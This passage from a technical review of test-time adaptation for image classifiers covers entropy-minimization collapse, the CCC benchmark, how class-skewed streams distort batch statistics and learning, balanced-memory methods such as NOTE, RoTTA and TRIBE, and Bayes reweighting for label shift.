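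They call the initial bias the "root cause" of collapse. The table alone can't show that, because the shifts with larger bias are also more severe. Their remedy is better evidence, because it prevented collapse in their experiments. It divides each input's loss by the share of recent predictions that went to the same class, which keeps the most-predicted class from dominating the update.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (ICML, 2026) turn the same idea into a theorem in *SaTeen*. They define the imbalanced prediction rate δ as the share of inputs assigned to the most predicted class. It ranges from 1/C, when all C classes are predicted equally often, to 1. Under certain assumptions, if δ is large enough, the average entropy update has a component in a direction that steadily raises the probability of the dominant class. Once that class is probable enough, the entropy surface doesn't curve back upwards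 along this direction, so nothing slows the movement down. The theorem doesn't give a value for this threshold on δ, but results from Nielen and colleagues' two hospitals suggest that it can lie between 63% and 85% for a problem with two classes.

Kang and Guo give a more exact bound for the final stage of collapse. If every input in a batch has the same most likely class, that class's average probability is at least e^(−L), where L is the average entropy. An average entropy of 0.1 therefore means an average probability of at least 90% for that class. The bound is correct, but it applies only to batches that have already collapsed for practical purposes. Kang and Guo argue that corruption can bring models that match images with text into this state, because it makes the internal features of different images more alike.

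A model can also fail without settling on one class. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a toy model, a batch normalization layer followed by a linear classifier, to separate two clouds of points. They added noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the clouds, and let Tent adjust the scale of each feature. With moderate noise, accuracy rose and stayed high. With stronger noise, it rose at first and then fell, because the scales shifted towards the noisy direction, where the points are so spread out that the classifier can easily make confident predictions. The data were centered and the model had no offset to adjust, so it could not put every point in one class. Instead, it made confident but wrong predictions while still predicting both classes. The scales also kept growing. Press and colleagues found the same growth in a real network, though it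 became visible only after accuracy had collapsed.

A model can also lower its entropy by inflating its logits, without learning anything useful. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, list this shortcut alongside the drift to a dominant class. They found the risk greater for weaker starting models, whose predictions are less reliable to learn from.

### Choosing which inputs to learn from

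One defense is to skip the inputs most likely to mislead the model. ETA, which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2022, is their method EATA without its penalty on weight changes. Let y be the predicted probabilities for an input and ȳ the average of earlier predictions. As Press and colleagues write it, the loss is

L = 1[H(y) < H₀ and |cos(y, ȳ)| < ε] · exp(H₀ − H(y)) · H(y)

The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, in which case the input contributes nothing. On ImageNet the entropy threshold H₀ is 0.4 · ln 1000 = 2.76, roughly the entropy of a prediction split evenly among 16 classes. Below the threshold, more confident predictions get more weight. The factor is 9.6 at an entropy of 0.5 and 1.3 at 2.5. This partly corrects the weakness that Ma and colleagues pointed out.

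The second condition filters out redundant predictions. The cosine measures how closely a prediction resembles the model's average output so far, and ε is 0.05. Suppose the earlier predictions cover the 1,000 classes almost evenly, apart from one class that is getting ahead. Once that class's share passes about 0.16%, against a fair share of 0.1%, ETA skips further confident predictions of it, so they no longer update the model. But both conditions depend on the model's own output, so neither would catch the toy model above, which was equally confident and equally wrong on both classes.

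SAR, Niu and colleagues' 2023 method, also has an entropy filter. They wanted to exclude images with large gradients, but the typical size of a gradient varies with the network and the corruption, which makes a general threshold hard to set. They filter on entropy instead because it always lies between 0 and ln C, where C is the number of classes. Excluding high-entropy images removes many of the large gradients, but some images that the model classifies confidently produce them too. To limit the damage from these, SAR moves the model toward flat regions of the loss surface, where a bad step changes the entropy only slightly.

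1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy at the current weights Θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to Θ + ρ · g/‖g‖, which approximates the worst point nearby.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to Θ and apply the second gradient there.

The extra pass roughly doubles the running time. In Liu and colleagues' timings on a transformer, SAR took 17 minutes 21 seconds and Tent took 8 minutes 35 seconds. Flatness is an imperfect guide, because a fully collapsed model is in a very flat region. SAR therefore also restores the original weights if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

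Liu and colleagues compared these methods on the ResNet-50 with group normalization, adapting it to one severity-5 corruption at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 19.8 | 11.3 | 33.6 | 69.3 |
| Tent | 6.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 70.5 |
| EATA | 30.9 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 70.1 |
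| SAR | 31.6 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 70.7 |
| SaTeen | 45.4 | 29.9 | 60.3 | 73.7 |

With selection, Tent clearly raises accuracy on noise and blur instead of lowering it, but selection doesn't fix the failure in fog. If the model labels a quarter of the foggy images as geysers before it adapts, many of the confident predictions that pass the filter are probably geysers too. The outcome is also hard to predict from the kind of corruption. On a vision transformer, Tent raised accuracy from 9.4% to 42.3% under Gaussian noise but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.7% under shot noise, although the two corruptions look much alike.

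SaTeen, Liu and colleagues' own method, checks what a prediction depends on. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and runs the model on the result. Shuffling destroys the shape of an object but leaves fog looking much like fog, so a prediction that survives it probably rests on the background. The loss is

L₁ = H(p(x)) − λ · CE(p(x̃), p(x))

where x̃ is the shuffled image, CE is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, and λ is 0.4. The second term weakens the reward for confidence when the two predictions agree. SaTeen learns from images with a low L₁, and adds a term that keeps their features close to those of earlier reliable images. It beat the frozen model on all 15 corruptions with both networks.

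*Adapt in the Wild* (2025), by SAR's developers, keeps SAR's filter and flat-minimum step and adds two terms to stop the network's features from collapsing.

### Why short tests missed the problem

By 2022, researchers commonly tested continual adaptation on concatenated ImageNet-C, which joins the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues saw three faults in it. The stream was too short to show whether a method with falling accuracy would level off or collapse. Some corruptions are much harder than others, which hides any trend in accuracy. The corruptions also change abruptly, while real conditions often change gradually, as when dust builds up on a camera.

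Their replacement, CCC, applies two corruptions to every image. They divided the severity scale into steps of 0.25, from 0 to 5, and measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for each combination of two corruptions and two severities. This took more than 463 million corrupted images. They used the results to plan a route from one corruption to the next, such as from motion blur to Gaussian noise. Each step either lowers the severity of the old corruption or raises that of the new one, whichever keeps the frozen model's accuracy closer to a target. The targets are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard.

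At each step, the stream supplies 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, depending on the speed, with random crops and flips. When the old corruption has faded out, a new transition begins. Each level of difficulty has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds and three corruption orders. A run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64, which is enough for roughly 110 transitions on CCC-Medium at the middle speed.

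The table shows Press and colleagues' accuracies with a ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

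Press and colleagues use "collapse" for any fall in accuracy below that of the frozen model. The older benchmark revealed collapse in Tent but not in CoTTA or ETA. ETA scored highest of the methods in the table on that benchmark, but it got about one image in 90 right on CCC-Medium.

The length of CCC-Medium can't fully explain ETA's collapse. If ETA had matched the frozen model over the first 750,000 images and then got every later image wrong, it would still have averaged 1.7% accuracy. It averaged 1.1%, so it usually failed before it had seen 750,000 images, the number in Concatenated ImageNet-C. The constant difficulty of CCC-Medium probably matters too. Concatenated ImageNet-C includes mild corruptions such as brightness, which may give a model a chance to recover. ETA stayed more accurate than the frozen model on CCC-Easy.

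Whether a model collapses also depends on the images. Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images without a collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no sign of collapse in Tent or EATA over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C, and Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% on the first encounter to 76.4% on the second. This result is sound for that stream, but it is little evidence of how Tent would behave on harder ones, because Tent can run on CIFAR-10-C for far longer without collapsing.

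### Methods without scheduled resets in 2026

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran the older methods on CCC, along with several newer ones, in a single code base. These are the methods' accuracies with ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| CoTTA | 17.50 | 9.83 | 1.52 |
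| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| EATA | 49.52 | 39.19 | 0.82 |
| SAR | 37.94 | 22.25 | 2.03 |
| PeTTA | 36.89 | 22.64 | 6.00 |
| CMF | 49.31 | 40.61 | 0.89 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |

PeTTA, CMF and ROID date from 2024, and all three tie the model in some way to its original weights. ROID repeatedly averages the adapted weights with the original ones and does well at every level. CMF lets its reference copy drift along with the adapted model, and it fails on CCC-Hard. SAR and PeTTA beat the frozen model at every level, but the frozen model is a weak baseline for a network with batch normalization. In the 2023 results, recomputing the batch statistics without any learning scored 27.9% on CCC-Medium and 6.8% on CCC-Hard. Of the seven methods in the table, only ROID beats recomputing the statistics at all three levels.

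ETA's failure on CCC-Hard is a collapse in the strict sense. Lim and colleagues tracked how often it predicted each of ten classes. Its predictions were varied at first, but the variety abruptly disappeared, and eventually ETA predicted none of the ten, although all classes were equally common in the stream.

The two sets of results disagree in places, even though the frozen model scores almost the same in both. On CCC-Medium, ETA scored 1.1% in the 2023 results and 19.03% in the 2026 results, with large differences between runs, so the moment of collapse seems to depend on details of the implementation. On CCC-Hard, EATA scored 8.7% in 2023, far above the frozen model, but 0.82% in 2026, below it.

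EATA's drop is most likely due to the penalty that holds important weights near their original values. EATA's official code uses clean ImageNet images to estimate which weights are important. Press and colleagues considered this a breach of the rule against using training data, so they used the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream instead. They also found that reducing the penalty's strength from 2,000 to 100 raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from 35.4% to 36.5% but lowered it on CCC-Hard from 8.7% to 3.8%. The 2026 scores are likewise better on CCC-Medium and much worse on CCC-Hard, as we would expect if the penalty had less effect in the newer code. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by running the two versions side by side.

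A stronger starting model doesn't remove the problem. Lim and colleagues also tested five methods without resets on a vision transformer, which when frozen scores 54.92% on CCC-Easy, 41.74% on CCC-Medium and 14.83% on CCC-Hard. ROID reached 60.85% on CCC-Easy and 52.19% on CCC-Medium, but only 14.30% on CCC-Hard, where its runs had a spread of 8.2 points, so it probably collapsed in only some of them. REM, a 2025 method, had the best scores on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, at 66.16% and 57.99%, but dropped to 10.97% on CCC-Hard. Only C-MAE beat the frozen transformer on CCC-Hard, with 26.92%, and it was almost 4 points worse than the frozen transformer on CCC-Easy.

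## How does an uneven run of classes mislead adaptation, and what repairs it?

Adaptation can collapse even when every class is equally common. An uneven mix of classes adds two more causes of failure. It distorts the batch statistics and skews the examples used in the learning step. Either problem can ruin a model that would have adapted well to the same fog if the stream had been shuffled.

Class skew comes in three kinds. The first is a short run of one class in a stream that is balanced over the day, such as cars in a traffic jam. The second is a long-tailed stream, which is uneven throughout, with cars outnumbering wheelchair users by perhaps a thousand to one in every hour of footage. In the third, a class that the model can still predict is missing from the stream, as pedestrians are on a motorway. A batch that contains only cars could come from any of these streams, but waiting longer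 before each update helps only with the first, because the other classes eventually turn up. In a long-tailed stream, a longer wait brings more of the same mix, and in the third kind the missing class never appears.

### Building a skewed stream

Most image benchmarks have no natural order, so researchers impose one. Gong and colleagues divide the stream into stretches. For each class, they draw proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into parts, and share out the class's images among the stretches accordingly. They then join the stretches end to end. Only the order changes, so a balanced test set stays balanced overall.

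A concentration parameter, δ, controls the skew. If there are two stretches and δ is 10, each typically gets between 40% and 60% of a class. If δ is 0.1, the usual setting in these experiments, there is about an 81% chance that one stretch gets more than 90% of the class. ImageNet-C has too few images per class for this procedure, so Gong and colleagues sorted its images by class.

Researchers create long-tailed streams by removing images. The standard method makes each class smaller than the one before by a constant ratio. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. With ten classes, 1,000 images in the largest and an imbalance factor of 100, the smallest class keeps 10 images and the three largest supply 79% of the stream.

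### How batch statistics hide the common class

Suppose a feature averages 0 for class A and 4 for class B, with variance 1 within each class. If a share π of the batch belongs to B, the batch has mean 4π and variance 1 + 16π(1 − π), because the gap between the classes adds to the spread. Batch normalization therefore sends a typical B to

(4 − 4π) / √(1 + 16π(1 − π))

The last column of the table gives accuracy assuming that the feature is normally distributed within each class and that later layers classify any value above 0 as B, which is the right rule for a balanced batch.

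| Share of B | Mean | Standard deviation | Typical A | Typical B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.24 | −0.89 | +0.89 | 98% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1.56 | −2.30 | +0.26 | 69% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.00 | none present | 0 | 50% |

A typical B in an all-B batch comes out at 0, as does a typical A in an all-A batch. Later layers therefore receive the same value in both cases, and the evidence for B is lost. The inputs themselves have not changed, and using the stored training statistics would have kept accuracy at 98% throughout.

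The errors fall on the common class. At 90% B, about a third of the B's drop below 0, while the few A's are further from the boundary than before. The harm ends with the next balanced batch.

### How the boundary passes a class that has not appeared

The learning step does more lasting damage. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a picture of red and green points on either side of a decision boundary. The first two batches contain only red points. Entropy minimization makes the model more confident about them by moving the boundary away from them, towards the empty region where the green points belong. When green points arrive in the third batch, the boundary has already moved past them, so the model classifies them as red.

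The earlier example of a model with a single adjustable offset shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose only cars are in view, and the model gives each a probability of 0.73 of being a car, or log-odds of +1. Every car pushes the offset up, and no pedestrians push it down. At a learning rate of 1, the offset passes 1 after five steps, and the next pedestrian, whose log-odds would be −1 without the offset, is classified as a car. High confidence prevented this mistake when the two classes were almost equally common, but here it only delays it. If the model starts out giving the correct class a probability of 0.95 for both cars and pedestrians, the mistake takes about 70 steps to appear.

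During the run of cars, the model makes no mistakes and its entropy falls, so it appears to be improving. Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimization on images sorted by class at three learning rates. Accuracy collapsed at two of them, but the entropy curves did not clearly show which two. A learning rate chosen on shuffled data is therefore unsafe. In their tests across 12 scenarios, settings tuned for one could leave the model up to 66 points less accurate than the frozen model in another.

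### What correlation cost in practice

Gong and colleagues measured the combined harm in 2022 with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, at the highest corruption severity. The table shows the average error in per cent on the same images in shuffled and correlated order.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, shuffled | CIFAR10-C, correlated | CIFAR100-C, shuffled | CIFAR100-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
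|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| New batch statistics only | 21.6 | 73.4 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 40.3 | 66.9 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 44.3 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 97.0 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

On CIFAR10-C, Tent more than halved the frozen model's error when the images were shuffled, but nearly doubled it when images of the same class tended to arrive together. Most of that increase came from recomputing the normalization statistics on each batch, which added 31 points to the frozen model's error. Tent's learning step added only 3 more. CoTTA's slow-moving teacher gave no protection, since CoTTA also normalizes with batch statistics. On CIFAR100-C, correlated classes removed the gains from adaptation but didn't make error much worse than the frozen model's, perhaps because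 a batch of 64 still contains a fair number of the 100 classes.

Gong and colleagues also tested on real sequences, including KITTI, a collection of video recorded from a car. They cropped each frame to its largest object, which belonged to one of nine classes, and added artificial rain. The frozen model had an error of 12.3%. New statistics raised this to 35.4%, and Tent raised it to 39.6%. NOTE, their own method, reached 10.9%, but its runs had a spread of 3.6 points, so it may not have improved on the frozen model. NOTE's gain was clearer on HARTH, where a model trained on motion sensors worn on the back had to recognize other people's activities from sensors on the thigh. The frozen model's error was 62.6%, Tent's was 64.1% and NOTE's was 51.0%.

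Larger batches helped most of the older methods because they are more likely to include several classes. But to be balanced, a batch would have to cover a longer period than the traffic jam, and the car can't wait that long for a prediction.

### Normalizing one image at a time

Group and layer normalization compute a separate mean and variance for each image, so a run of car images can't distort the normalization. Niu and colleagues (2023) compared these methods with batch normalization on a stream of 1,000 steps, one for each ImageNet class, with 100 images per step. At each step, one class had probability q_max and every other class had probability q_min. The stream is shuffled when q_max/q_min is 1 and in strict class order when the ratio is infinite.

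Tent's accuracy with batch normalization fell steeply as the ratio rose. With group or layer normalization, it held up at severity 3. At severity 5, Tent with group normalization did worse than the frozen model even at a ratio of 1, an example of the collapse that can happen on balanced streams. The next table gives the average accuracy in per cent over the 15 corruptions at severity 5 when samples arrive in strict class order.

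| Network and normalization | Frozen | Tent | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 18.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | not reported |
| ResNet-50, group | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Vision transformer, layer | 29.9 | 47.3 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

With batch normalization, Tent cut accuracy from 59.0% to 5.0% even on brightness, the mildest corruption. The same procedure raised the transformer's accuracy by 17 points. The transformer averaged 47.7% in a separate test where Tent updated it on one image at a time, so class order seems to have lowered its accuracy very little.

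The networks in this comparison also differ in architecture or in how well they performed before adaptation, so normalization may not explain the whole difference. The comparison is also limited because each class's run lasted only 100 images, or one to two batches of 64, before another class moved the boundary elsewhere, while a traffic jam can last much longer. Layer normalization removes the problem with the statistics, but it doesn't stop the learning step from moving the boundary past an absent class.

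NOTE offers a version of this idea for networks with batch normalization. Its instance-aware normalization starts from the stored training mean and corrects it only if the current image is far from it. For one feature, let μ_image be its mean over the L positions in the image. The layer uses

μ = μ_train + ψ(μ_image − μ_train; α · s), with s = σ_train / √L

Here s is the standard error that a mean over L independent positions would have, and α is 4. The function ψ(x; λ) returns 0 when x is between −λ and λ, and otherwise moves x towards 0 by λ. In the earlier fog example, the training mean was 2, the standard deviation was 1, and fog lowered the mean to 0.8. With 64 positions, s is 0.125 and the threshold, αs, is 0.5. The foggy image's mean is 1.2 below the training mean, so the layer subtracts the 0.7 beyond the threshold from the training mean, giving 1.3. An image with a mean of 2.3 would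 cause no correction, because it is within 0.5 of the training mean. The layer treats the variance in the same way.

Other images in the batch have no influence, so the model can predict from a single image. But Gong and colleagues built this layer into their networks during training, and for ImageNet they fine-tuned the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) on clean images. An operator who has only a finished network can't do this.

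### Keeping a balanced memory

To protect the learning step, NOTE trains the model on a small memory of earlier inputs instead of the latest batch. The memory holds 64 inputs with their predicted classes, and the model updates from it after every 64 new inputs. Gong and colleagues call the procedure prediction-balanced reservoir sampling.

1. Predict the class, and add one to the count n of inputs seen with that prediction.
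2. If the memory has room, store the input.
3. If the memory is full, find the class with the most stored inputs. If the new input belongs to a different class, it replaces a random member of that largest class.
4. If the new input belongs to the largest class, it replaces a random member of its own class with probability m/n, where m is the number of that class in the memory.

After 1,000 cars, a memory that holds 20 of them has a 2% chance of storing the next one, so a long traffic jam changes the memory very little. At each update, the stored mean and variance move 1% of the way towards those of the memory, and one entropy-minimization step updates γ and β, as in Tent.

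Gong and colleagues also tested the parts separately on correlated streams. The figures are errors in per cent.

| Version | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 42.3 | 66.6 |
| Instance-aware normalization only | 24.6 | 54.5 |
| Balanced memory only | 27.5 | 51.7 |
| Both | 21.1 | 47.0 |
| Instance-aware normalization, plain reservoir | 20.5 | 48.2 |

The normalization layer alone, which learns nothing from the stream, supplies most of the gain on CIFAR10-C. The last row replaces the balanced memory with a reservoir, which keeps a random sample of everything seen and ignores the predicted classes. Balancing was slightly worse than the reservoir on CIFAR10-C and only 1.2 points better on CIFAR100-C, although Gong and colleagues conclude that balancing is better. The small difference makes sense for a stream that is balanced overall, because a random sample of the past is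 already roughly balanced.

A sample of the whole past is less useful when conditions keep changing. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) ran correlated streams through all 15 corruptions in turn. NOTE's error on CIFAR100-C rose from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last. The test may be a little unfair to NOTE, which is designed for networks trained with its own layer, because the paper used networks from a public collection.

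Their method, RoTTA, prefers recent and confident inputs. It divides N memory slots equally among C classes and gives each stored input a score

H = 1 / (1 + e^(−A/N)) + U / ln C

where A is the input's age, counted in later inputs, and U is the entropy of its prediction. If a new input's class is below its quota and the memory has room, RoTTA stores it. If the memory is full, the input competes with members of the largest class, and if its own class has reached its quota, it competes with members of that class. The competitor with the highest score leaves if the newcomer's score is lower.

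Age can add at most 0.5 to the score, since the first term starts at 0.5 and never exceeds 1. An input from last week's fog with a very confident prediction can therefore stay if the new inputs are uncertain enough. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that old or unreliable inputs can remain, because balance has priority. To reduce the influence of old inputs, they multiply each input's loss by a factor that falls from 0.5 for a new input to 0.27 at an age of 64 and 0.12 at 128. The quota also does little to balance the memory when there are many classes. With 64 slots and 100 classes, at least 36 classes have no input in the memory at any time.

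For normalization, RoTTA keeps a running mean and variance that move 5% of the way towards the memory's mean and variance at each update. They take about 14 updates to cover half the distance to a new value, so a short jam barely affects them. A student model then learns from a teacher model's predictions on the stored inputs. Yuan and colleagues replaced each part in turn with a more common choice and obtained these errors.

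| Version | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| With current batch statistics | 75.4 | 51.3 |
| With the current batch instead of the memory | 47.1 | 46.3 |
| With plain entropy minimization | 78.2 | 95.0 |

RoTTA needs all three parts to beat the frozen model clearly. The version in the bottom row collapsed even though it had a class-balanced memory and steady statistics. RoTTA did slightly worse than the frozen model on some milder corruptions, such as altered brightness on CIFAR10-C, where its error was 11.2% against the frozen model's 9.3%.

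### Long tails and what happens to rare classes

Running statistics smooth out a traffic jam, but in a long-tailed stream they settle on the uneven mix. In 2024, Su, Xu and Jia, in *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, proposed keeping a separate mean μ_k and variance σ_k² for every class k. Each new input updates only the statistics of its predicted class. The layer then combines them as if all C classes were equally common:

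μ = (1/C) Σ μ_k  and  σ² = (1/C) Σ [σ_k² + (μ − μ_k)²]

In the two-class example, this gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 for any mix of classes. A typical B comes out at +0.89 even in an all-B batch, if the predicted classes are right and the layer already has good statistics for A.

Su and colleagues' full method, TRIBE, adds a student, a teacher, and an anchor that keeps the original weights. The student learns from the teacher's confident predictions, and a penalty discourages the teacher's predictions from moving far from the anchor's. They tested it on correlated streams that pass through all 15 corruptions, and reported error per input and per class. Error per input counts every image equally, so common classes dominate it. Error per class averages the error rates of the classes, so a class with 10 images counts as much as one with 1,000. These are the results on CIFAR10-C,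 in per cent.

| Method | Balanced overall | Factor 100, per input | Factor 100, per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| New batch statistics only | 75.2 | 70.0 | 50.7 |
| Tent | 86.0 | 71.1 | 58.6 |
| NOTE | 31.1 | 42.6 | 30.8 |
| RoTTA | 25.2 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| TRIBE | 16.1 | 19.5 | 24.7 |

The frozen model does about equally well on common and rare classes. With new batch statistics, the error averaged over inputs is 19 points higher than the error averaged over classes, so the common classes are misclassified more often. The two-class example predicts this pattern, but Su and colleagues give the opposite explanation, that statistics biased towards the majority cause the model to misclassify the minority.

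The learning step harms the rare classes. Compared with new statistics alone, Tent raises the error averaged over inputs by 1 point and the error averaged over classes by 8. On CIFAR100-C at the same factor, it raises them by 10 and 26 points. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would miss much of this loss. The rare classes may also matter most, such as wheelchair users on a road full of cars.

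Su and colleagues' tests of TRIBE's parts show the same pattern more sharply. With a factor of 100 on CIFAR10-C, balanced normalization without any learning had an error of 29.0% per input and 26.4% per class. Adding the teacher and student without the anchor raised these to 36.6% and 65.9%, so balanced statistics did not protect rare classes from the learning step. Adding the anchor as well lowered them to 19.5% and 24.7%. Learning therefore helped only with the anchor, and even then nearly all the benefit went to the common classes.

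Su and colleagues also report results for a factor of 200, but their per-class figures for CIFAR100-C look unreliable. Each class has only 100 images per corruption, so the standard recipe would leave 13 classes with none. The frozen model's error per class drops from 45.9% to 39.9% between factors of 100 and 200, as it would if the 13 empty classes were counted as free of errors.

### Newer designs for skew and input shift together

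Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *BP-TTA* that RoTTA trains only on its memory, which lags behind when conditions change. Their method builds each training batch from the current inputs and uses a memory to fill the gaps. With ten classes and a batch of 64, the target is about six images per class. If the current batch has more than six of a class, BP-TTA keeps those with the most confident predictions. If it has fewer, BP-TTA adds the most confident ones from the memory, and if there are still too few, it repeats the most confident image until the class reaches the target.

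This reduces the delay when the batch is moderately uneven. In a traffic jam, however, the current batch supplies only six cars, and the other nine tenths of the training batch must still come from the memory. BP-TTA penalizes age more heavily than RoTTA does, with a term that grows exponentially. But a stored input leaves only when a newer one with the same predicted class arrives, so the pedestrians in the memory may date from the last time the vehicle encountered any, when the weather may have been different.

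BP-TTA also keeps a prototype for each class, a typical point in the network's feature space. The prototypes start from the network's final-layer weights and move towards the features of new inputs that the network classifies confidently. A loss then draws each input's features towards the prototype of its class and away from the others. This could help with missing classes, since even a class that never appears has a prototype from the original training. Huang and colleagues report better results than recent methods on three datasets that combine skew with changing conditions.

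A different approach weights the classes instead of resampling the inputs. Ni, Lyu and colleagues, in *Maintaining Consistent Inter-Class Topology in Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), compute the average features, or center, of each predicted class and add a loss that pushes the centers apart. Their method, Topological Consistency Adaptation, weights each pair of classes by how common the two are in recent batches, using the square root of the counts. If a batch has 49 cars and one pedestrian, the ratio of the class weights is 7 to 1 instead of 49 to 1. The rare class still gets less weight than the common one, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid relying on a center computed from one image, but it doesn't balance learning between the classes.

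The weighting reduced error from 15.4% to 14.9% on CIFAR10-C, from 31.0% to 29.8% on CIFAR100-C and from 61.0% to 59.5% on ImageNet-C. These were standard streams without deliberate skew, so the gains come from handling the chance unevenness of ordinary batches. Ni and colleagues say that the weighting can also cope with a batch of a single class. In their closest test, which used batches of one image, the method's error on CIFAR10-C was 61.5%, compared with 43.5% for the frozen model. This gives the claim little support, but it doesn't disprove it, because a batch of one image also gives very poor statistics.

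### When the labels in the memory are wrong

All of these methods except the plain reservoir balance the predicted classes, because the true ones are unknown. Suppose 90 of every 100 objects are cars and 10 are pedestrians, and fog makes the model mistake 18 of the cars for pedestrians, so that it predicts 28 pedestrians in all. A memory with 32 slots for each predicted class will then hold about 53 cars and 11 pedestrians. Its predicted labels are balanced, but 82% of its objects are cars. The share of wrong labels also rises, from 18% in the stream to 32% in the memory, because balancing enlarges the group that contains the mistakes.

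Per-class statistics have the same weakness. If 20% of the B's in the two-class example are labeled A, regardless of their value on this feature, balanced normalization sends a typical B to +0.75 in a balanced stream but only +0.39 in a stream that is 90% B. That is not far above the +0.26 from ordinary batch statistics. Su and colleagues address this by blending in an update that ignores predicted classes. They give this update no weight on CIFAR10-C, a weight of 0.1 on CIFAR100-C and 0.5 on ImageNet-C, where the predictions are least reliable. Without labels, an operator would have to guess how reliable the predictions are to choose this weight.

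Selecting confident predictions for the memory helps if wrong predictions have lower confidence than correct ones, but the foggy images mistaken for geysers suggest that an operator can't rely on this. NOTE collapsed on CIFAR100-C, and RoTTA collapsed with plain entropy minimization, so a balanced memory is not enough to prevent collapse when the model's own predictions are the only training signal.

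The problem is most severe when a class is missing. If every object is a car and the model mistakes 5% of them for pedestrians, 5% of the labels in the stream are wrong, but a memory that fills half its slots with predicted pedestrians has wrong labels in half its slots. BP-TTA could fill the pedestrian quota by repeating a single mistake. A plain reservoir would keep the share of wrong labels at about 5%, and in Gong and colleagues' tests it barely hurt performance on streams that were balanced overall. It would not help with a long tail, though, because a random sample of an uneven stream is just as uneven.

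## Can a changed class mix be told apart from changed inputs?

When only the class mix changes, a model's features still describe each object correctly, so its weights don't need to change. But its final probabilities need adjusting, because they reflect the class frequencies in the training data. Suppose the driving model's training data had equal numbers of cars and pedestrians, and the model gives a blurred object a 0.6 probability of being a car. On a street where nine in ten objects are pedestrians, that probability is too high, even if the object looks the same as it would have in training.

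### Reweighting the output

By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) · p(y). If p(x|y) stays fixed, only the second factor changes, so

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) · p_new(y) / p_old(y)

and the results then need rescaling so that they add up to 1. For the blurred object, this gives 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12 for car and 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72 for pedestrian. Dividing both by their sum, 0.84, gives about 0.14 and 0.86, so the model should now call the object a pedestrian.

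This correction involves no learning, so it can't cause forgetting, and an operator can drop it as soon as the class mix returns to normal. But it requires the new class frequencies, which an unlabelled stream doesn't supply directly.

### Estimating class frequencies without labels

Counting the model's predictions gives a biased estimate of the class mix. Suppose the model can only detect whether an object looks narrow or wide. In training, 80% of pedestrians and 20% of cars looked narrow, so it labels every narrow object a pedestrian and every wide one a car, assigning each label a probability of 0.8. If 90% of the objects on the street are pedestrians, then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them all look narrow, so the model labels 74% as pedestrians.

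An operator who knows the model's error rates can work backwards. If π is the true share of pedestrians, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.74, so π = 0.9. With more classes there is one such equation for each predicted class ŷ:

p_new(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) · p_new(y)

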